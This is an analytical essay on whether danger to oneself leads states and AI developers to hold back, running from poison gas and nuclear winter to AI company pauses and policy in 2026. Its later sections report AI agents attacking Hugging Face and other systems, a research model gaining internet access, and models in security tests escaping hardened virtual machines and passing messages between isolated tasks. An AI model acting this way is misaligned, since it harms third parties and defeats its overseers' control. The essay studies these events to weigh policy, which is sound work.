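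The army came to rely more on shells and on the Livens projector, a simple mortar that threw drums of gas into the enemy's lines, so the wind near its own lines mattered less. Both sides used gas until the end of the war, by which time it had killed about 90,000 people. After its Patriot missiles shot down friendly aircraft, the American army also kept the weapon and tried to make it safer for its own side.

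Britain and Germany both had large stocks of gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other's troops. Historians usually attribute this largely to fear of retaliation. If so, each side held back because the other could strike back, and the risk of gas harming the side that used it mattered little.

### Would an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the explosion would be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion would release more heat, which might make the surrounding air fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. That would kill everyone, including the people of whichever country had set off the bomb.

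Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan and discuss it with his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, another of the physicists, checked the calculation. For the fire to spread, burning air has to gain energy from fusion faster than it loses it as radiation. Bethe found that the air would lose energy much too quickly, and work on the bomb continued.

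In August 1946, after the United States had already exploded five atomic bombs, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in detail in a report. They found that energy losses exceeded gains at any temperature the air might reach. Even so, they recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Compton claimed in an interview many years later that he would rather have let the Nazis win than risk ending human life, and the interviewer reported that he would accept a risk of at most about three in a million. Bethe insisted that such a disaster had never been a real possibility. If Compton remembered correctly, a shared danger could have stopped the project in the middle of a war, against an enemy that might have been building the same bomb. He never had to make that choice because the calculation made the danger seem negligible.

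The choice would have been hard because, if air could catch fire, a German bomb would have ignited it just as surely as an American one. American restraint would have saved nobody if Germany had gone on to build the bomb. But a convincing calculation might have frightened German scientists too. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. Germany probably cut back its bomb project in 1942 because its leaders had learned that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, rather than because of this danger.

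Calculating a weapon's dangers before building it is a useful precaution only if the calculation is right. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Physicists in 1942 had equations that could show whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but nobody has anything similar for predicting whether a superintelligence would escape control.

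### Nuclear winter

A nuclear attack might also ruin the attacker's own climate. In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the land in the northern hemisphere. Harvests would fail even in countries that had not been bombed. A state that destroyed its enemy in a surprise attack could then starve even if the enemy never fired back.

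The risk of nuclear winter gives a state a selfish reason not to launch a first strike, whether or not its rival can retaliate. But both superpowers already expected retaliation. If a first strike has a 95% chance of provoking retaliation that destroys the attacker, nuclear winter changes the outcome for the attacker only in the remaining 5% of cases.

The discovery that nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter also had little visible effect on what the superpowers built. In a 1985 report to Congress, the US Defense Department argued that this possibility made deterrence even more important and supported its existing policies, including work on missile defence. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide kept rising until 1986, when it reached about 70,000.

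It then fell steeply, and Gorbachev later said that the models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him and others to act. He also had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including a failing economy. The main cuts came through treaties in 1987 and 1991, under which both sides reduced their weapons and inspected each other. If fear of nuclear winter helped bring about these treaties, it did so by making leaders more willing to negotiate. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued in 1986 that the cooling would be much milder than first forecast, although later studies with better climate models have revived the worry.

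A leader who believed the worst forecasts could still keep thousands of warheads as a deterrent, because only firing them would fill the sky with smoke. Nuclear states still have about 12,000 warheads. An AI developer might not be able to own a superintelligence without taking on the risks of using it, since it could be dangerous as soon as it was running.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. It might spread through people, animals and crops with very little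 to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in the journal *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. They called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and on funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Nobody could make mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least another decade. Some of them had been interested in making them. Kate Adamala, a chemist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped before the warning appeared, without waiting for other laboratories to stop.

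In 2025 scientists held conferences on mirror life in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. Most of the disagreement has been about where research should stop. Mirror versions of individual molecules are harmless by themselves and may make good medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly. Some chemists fear that strict rules would block this work. Others worry that certain steps, such as building a mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins), would make it much easier to build a complete mirror bacterium.

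Scientists' decision not to make mirror bacteria is the clearest case of people holding back from something because it might kill them along with everyone else. However, no army or government depended on the result, and the scientists gave up very little, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell and no company was earning money from one. Their restraint is also untested, because nobody has yet been able to make a mirror bacterium.

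### Which features went with restraint?

The table compares the six cases.

| Case | Who would suffer | What the owner expected to lose by stopping | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| American biological weapons, 1969 | Target countries, and perhaps everyone in an epidemic | Very little | The United States gave them up |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s and 1980s | Target countries, and Soviet citizens near the sites | A promising new kind of weapon | The programme grew, and moved after a leak |
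| Poison gas, 1915 | German troops, and British troops when the wind was wrong | A reply to German gas | The British improved the delivery |
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942 | Everyone | The atomic bomb | Scientists calculated that it wouldn't happen |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Most of the world, including the attacker | The nuclear deterrent | Stockpiles grew, then fell under treaties |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Everyone | Very little | Scientists called for nobody to make them |

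The size of the danger does not explain who held back. Nuclear winter threatened far more Americans than the germs at Pine Bluff did, but the United States gave up the germs and kept its nuclear weapons. With both the American germs and mirror bacteria, those who stopped lost very little, and they could use something else for most of the same purposes. In the rule for when holding back is worthwhile, a low G seems to have mattered more than a high s × H.

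However, states decided based on how valuable they expected the weapons to be, and such expectations can change quickly. Soviet officers saw little use for biological weapons in the 1960s, but that changed when genetic engineering seemed to offer much better ones. Advanced AI resembles the Soviet weapons more than the American ones, because the companies and governments building it expect it to be enormously valuable.

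States also kept a dangerous weapon when they thought they could make it safer for themselves. Britain found better ways to deliver gas, and the Soviet Union moved its anthrax to the steppe. Neither remedy would work against a danger that everyone shares, because no one can move it elsewhere. An AI developer might still go ahead because it believed it had found a remedy.

Six cases are too few to settle much. They are well known partly because something dramatic happened. Officials who dropped a dangerous idea early may have left no record, so restraint may have been more common than it appears. But leaders also have reason to exaggerate how much their fears for humanity influenced them, as Nixon may have done. The American and Soviet germ programmes influenced each other, so they aren't really separate evidence.

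The Soviet programme alone shows that danger to the owner does not always produce restraint. But the leaks in Moscow and Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people in a country of well over a hundred million. No government in the six cases believed that building the weapon would probably destroy its own country even if nobody else built one. The physicists of 1942 came closest to facing that choice, but because of Bethe's calculation they did not have to make it.

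## Have AI companies and governments held back when endangered themselves?

Models of restraint are used to work out what a self-interested developer should do, but real people may act differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online to race each other, each running an imaginary company. The game closely resembles the simulated race in *Humans Are More Diverse*, with the same choice in each round between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Unsafe development also paid more. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and the company that got furthest won a prize.

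Each round of unsafe development raised a player's own chance of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player who chose unsafe development in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of one, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but players chose unsafe development about equally often in both versions. Players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. In the main analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor was the opponent's last move. When the two were level and the player had just chosen safe development, an unsafe move by the opponent almost doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next.

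A simple calculation suggests that the danger should have mattered a lot. The table shows a player's average earnings under the game's rules if each player sticks to one choice for nine rounds.

| Chance of a setback if always unsafe | Both safe | Only this player unsafe | Only the opponent unsafe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

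At 10%, unsafe development is the dominant choice. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, in which a player should choose safe development only if the opponent is likely enough to do the same. The chance of that has to be above about 68% in the first case, but only above about 3% in the second.

Real players could switch between safe and unsafe play from round to round, which made the danger easier to avoid. One unsafe round out of nine would be enough to beat an opponent who always played safe, and even in the most dangerous version it would carry only a 10% chance of a setback. This may explain some of the unsafe play.

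Fernández Domingos and Han also found the link with the opponent's last move in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and they warn that it may not be causal. The most a player could lose was the money from a short game. Such a game can show that people in a race may pay more attention to their rival than to a danger that is entirely their own, but it can't establish what executives would do if they thought they might die, especially since they have months to think and staff to work out the odds.

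### OpenAI's two pauses

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" hacking abilities. It slowed work on Astra and stopped internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it disclosed a broader pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release.

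OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra as two reasons for slowing down. The attack had endangered OpenAI too, since its agents had also taken over one of its own research clusters. Astra's hacking ability was mainly a danger to other people, though a model very good at hacking could also attack the company training it.

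OpenAI had already promised to pause development when a model reached the critical level, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The promise was part of its Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself. The two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons.

The company told reporters that it had "incurred great cost" but gave no total. Experts estimated that investigating the Hugging Face attack had used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. The new safeguards also add about 20% to the computing power that some parts of training need. If that applied to an entire ten-week training run, the run would take two weeks longer on the same chips, the same amount of time OpenAI lost to the pause.

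OpenAI resumed training after strengthening its research environments and extending its monitoring, but kept its largest planned run on hold. It had released GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating all of its most capable models until 1 October. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the pause, argues that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

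OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company's most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual computers, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate.

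OpenAI later said the second pause had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set the company back weeks to months in total.

OpenAI paused both times without waiting for its rivals. Four days before OpenAI announced the first pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both of OpenAI's pauses were brief, and in August it kept working on its products and some of its research. It made repairs and carried on, as the American army did after the Patriot accidents.

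### Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview

Anthropic's clearest act of restraint in 2026 concerned a danger to other people. On 7 April it revealed that Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Anyone with access to the model might have used it to break into banks or hospitals. Anthropic therefore offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

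Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted, but after about two months, in June, it released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder called the first public model in the Mythos class. Fable 5 had safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic gave up two months of sales to the general public, but there is no good estimate of what those sales would have been worth. The restriction also benefited the company. It probably made Mythos Preview harder for rivals to copy through distillation, and it spared Anthropic the blame it would have received if a criminal had used the model to shut down a hospital.

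Anthropic held its model back for longer than either of OpenAI's pauses lasted. It would have released the model at once if the harm had been purely external and it had cared only about itself. But Anthropic withheld a finished model from the public and could still use it and train the next one, while OpenAI interrupted its own development. A company worried about misuse can often limit who uses its AI, but that would not help if the AI might escape during training.

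### Why the companies said they could not slow alone

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow progress deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

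The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". In a comment beside the petition, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that slowing down would give people time they badly needed, "but no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

This claim conflicts slightly with what Gao's employer did over the next two months. The signers may have meant a much longer slowdown. A company can burn a few weeks of its lead, in Carlsmith's phrase, but not several years.

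Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. It may be closer to a stag hunt if the petition's signers meant what they wrote. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the petition "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such knowledge is much more useful in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma.

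Some developers may not want to slow down even if everyone else does. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, but Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed its approach the same day, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). He argued that preaching doom and centralising control over AI was more dangerous, although his own chief scientist had signed the petition.

In September Amodei went further than the petition and called for companies to slow down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a large group of misaligned agents might behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of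 dollars of damage. Most of the harm would fall on others, but the agents' developer would be harmed too, because every AI company depends on the internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees and let them work inside the company. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help to do this because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

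Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and that step, letting evaluators in, doesn't require it to build anything more slowly. But the evaluators could make it easier for other companies to slow down, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, if they were free to report what they saw.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay. According to Siddiqui, Altman had already raised the possibility at an OpenAI staff meeting that the company and its rivals could pause voluntarily, although he might have found it hard to get the rivals to agree.

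Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was making AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone might help it stay ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also describes a race in which the leader has much more reason to pause than the laggard. Amodei's fear of disaster and his company's commercial interest might therefore both lead him to the same proposal, and outsiders can't easily tell which matters more.

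In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI would bring great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He also believes that AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise applies whatever rivals do, but it relies on Anthropic to judge whether its own AI is safe, at a time when the company would have the most to lose by stopping.

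### What the White House Accord leaves out

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord. The companies promised to set up strong internal controls and to have an independent auditor check whether they worked. A committee of each company's board would review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

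The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint about ten people to watch over it. The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", but for now a company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

The accord also does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so Gan expects it to reduce the danger without slowing the race. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the same day. Basu summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

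Trump also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But a company can police a rival only if it knows what the rival is doing. If the auditors report only to the board of the company they audit, its rivals may learn nothing from them. OpenAI could then follow every step of the accord without giving Google any evidence that it was being careful, so Google would have no more reason to slow down than before.

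No Chinese company signed the accord, so if American companies ever wanted to use it to agree on a slower pace, they would still face the argument that China would keep going.

### Washington, Beijing and the price of slowing down

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against a pause a few days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

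Bessent treats China's choice as fixed and coming second as close to the worst possible outcome. If he is right about both, and a second builder adds little to a shared danger, then self-interest favours racing even if the danger is large. But he was not discussing whether the United States and China could slow down together. If American officials are wrong about China's choice, they may be passing up an outcome both countries would prefer.

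Some Chinese officials and party writers take the danger seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on this kind of risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Earlier that month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

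These statements make it more likely that China sees enough danger to want a joint slowdown, but neither commits China to slowing down. A country that is behind might also have a strategic reason to publicise the danger, since a joint slowdown would leave it less far behind than losing the race would. American officials would learn more from seeing China give something up than from an essay, which takes little effort to publish.

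According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help if AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, but it wouldn't help either government find out whether the other was racing to develop AI.

Parrack, writing for Forethought, argues that the United States could slow AI research without losing its main advantage over China, even if China didn't slow down. He considers a cap on the computing power that companies use for research, which would still let them sell the AI they already have. American AI is only a few months ahead of Chinese AI, but the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI, which Parrack thinks is the more important advantage.

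He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese competitor and can do research about 1.9 times as fast. Speed rises more slowly than computing power because researchers can't do everything in parallel. His figures imply that it rises roughly with the square root of computing power. The American company could then match its competitor's speed with about 29% of its computing power. If it used twice as much computing power for research as its competitor, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and still have about 43% of its computing power left for safety and other work.

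The United States could use the computing power it doesn't spend on research to run more AI workers. If China spent half of its computing power on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left as China (8.5 units to 0.5). Parrack suggests that the United States could then run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker.

He also thinks that the United States might progress just as fast overall if it slowed down, because a steadier pace could prevent both escapes and cancelled releases like OpenAI's. It could also use the time to protect its models from theft, since a lead is worth little if China can quickly steal it. All of this lowers G for the American government in the rule for when holding back is worthwhile.

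OpenAI's closest competitors include Anthropic and Google, and a customer who leaves OpenAI for one of them doesn't weaken the United States. A slowdown that does little harm to the country could therefore badly hurt the first company to try it. The estimate is a stronger argument for a rule binding every American developer than for restraint by any one of them.

The estimate also depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. If a Chinese company discovered a much more efficient way to train AI, the United States might not notice until it had lost its lead. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear a unilateral slowdown partly because freely downloadable Chinese models are closing the gap. Parrack's square-root relationship may also no longer hold once AI does most of the research.

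Slowing down also doesn't always make the leader's country safer, because a less careful follower may catch up, as in Gan's example of a ceiling on risk. Parrack's proposal might avoid this if the United States could stay ahead at the slower pace. But he assumes that slowing down is good for safety, so his estimate can't settle whether it is.

His examples also show a problem with relying on national self-interest. He argues that OpenAI's agents could harm the American public, but they also took over a German software wiki and got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Cassandra Steer, a reader, pointed out that harms like these are international. An American government that counted only losses at home would undervalue preventing them.

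### Fear, reputation, law and conscience

The order of events at OpenAI is some of the best evidence about what makes a company stop. In early July, when its agents' message board was causing trouble mainly for OpenAI, the company restarted its tests within days. It stopped training for weeks only after the agents attacked another company and the attack became public.

Between early July and August, the publicity changed, but OpenAI also learned that its agents were much more dangerous than it had thought, including to its own systems. A company that cared only about its own computers might have stopped at that point too, but it would have had little reason to tell reporters about it, or to hold Astra back because of what other people might do with it.

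Reputation probably mattered, because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, and investors may not want to buy into a company that has lost control of its product. But investors also want growth, so their pressure doesn't always favour restraint. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on market pressure.

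Freedman also thought that more researchers would have left OpenAI if there had been no pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives". By resigning, researchers like Coxon can turn a harm that the company shares with everyone, or doesn't suffer at all, into a loss for that company alone, like the one in the RAND game. That could favour restraint whatever rivals did, provided that careless companies lost their best researchers to careful ones. If every company were equally careless, it would work only if researchers left the industry.

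No law required OpenAI to pause, but by 10 August members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). A company that expects regulation may restrain itself in the hope of milder rules. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York politician, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits while its leaders warned about the danger. OpenAI may sincerely want to be careful and still prefer to set its own safety standards.

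Conscience is hard to rule out as a motive for holding back. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview even though most of the likely victims were strangers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He may have feared for himself, for other people or for OpenAI, and most people in his position would probably fear for all three.

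The strongest evidence that danger to itself can restrain a developer would be a long, expensive pause that nobody outside had demanded, taken while its rivals kept building. AI companies disclosed no such pause in 2026. OpenAI's pauses came closest, but they lasted weeks and followed a public scandal. No government slowed its own country's AI development. However, a company that cancelled a frightening experiment might never tell anyone, especially if doing so would reveal the experiment to its rivals.
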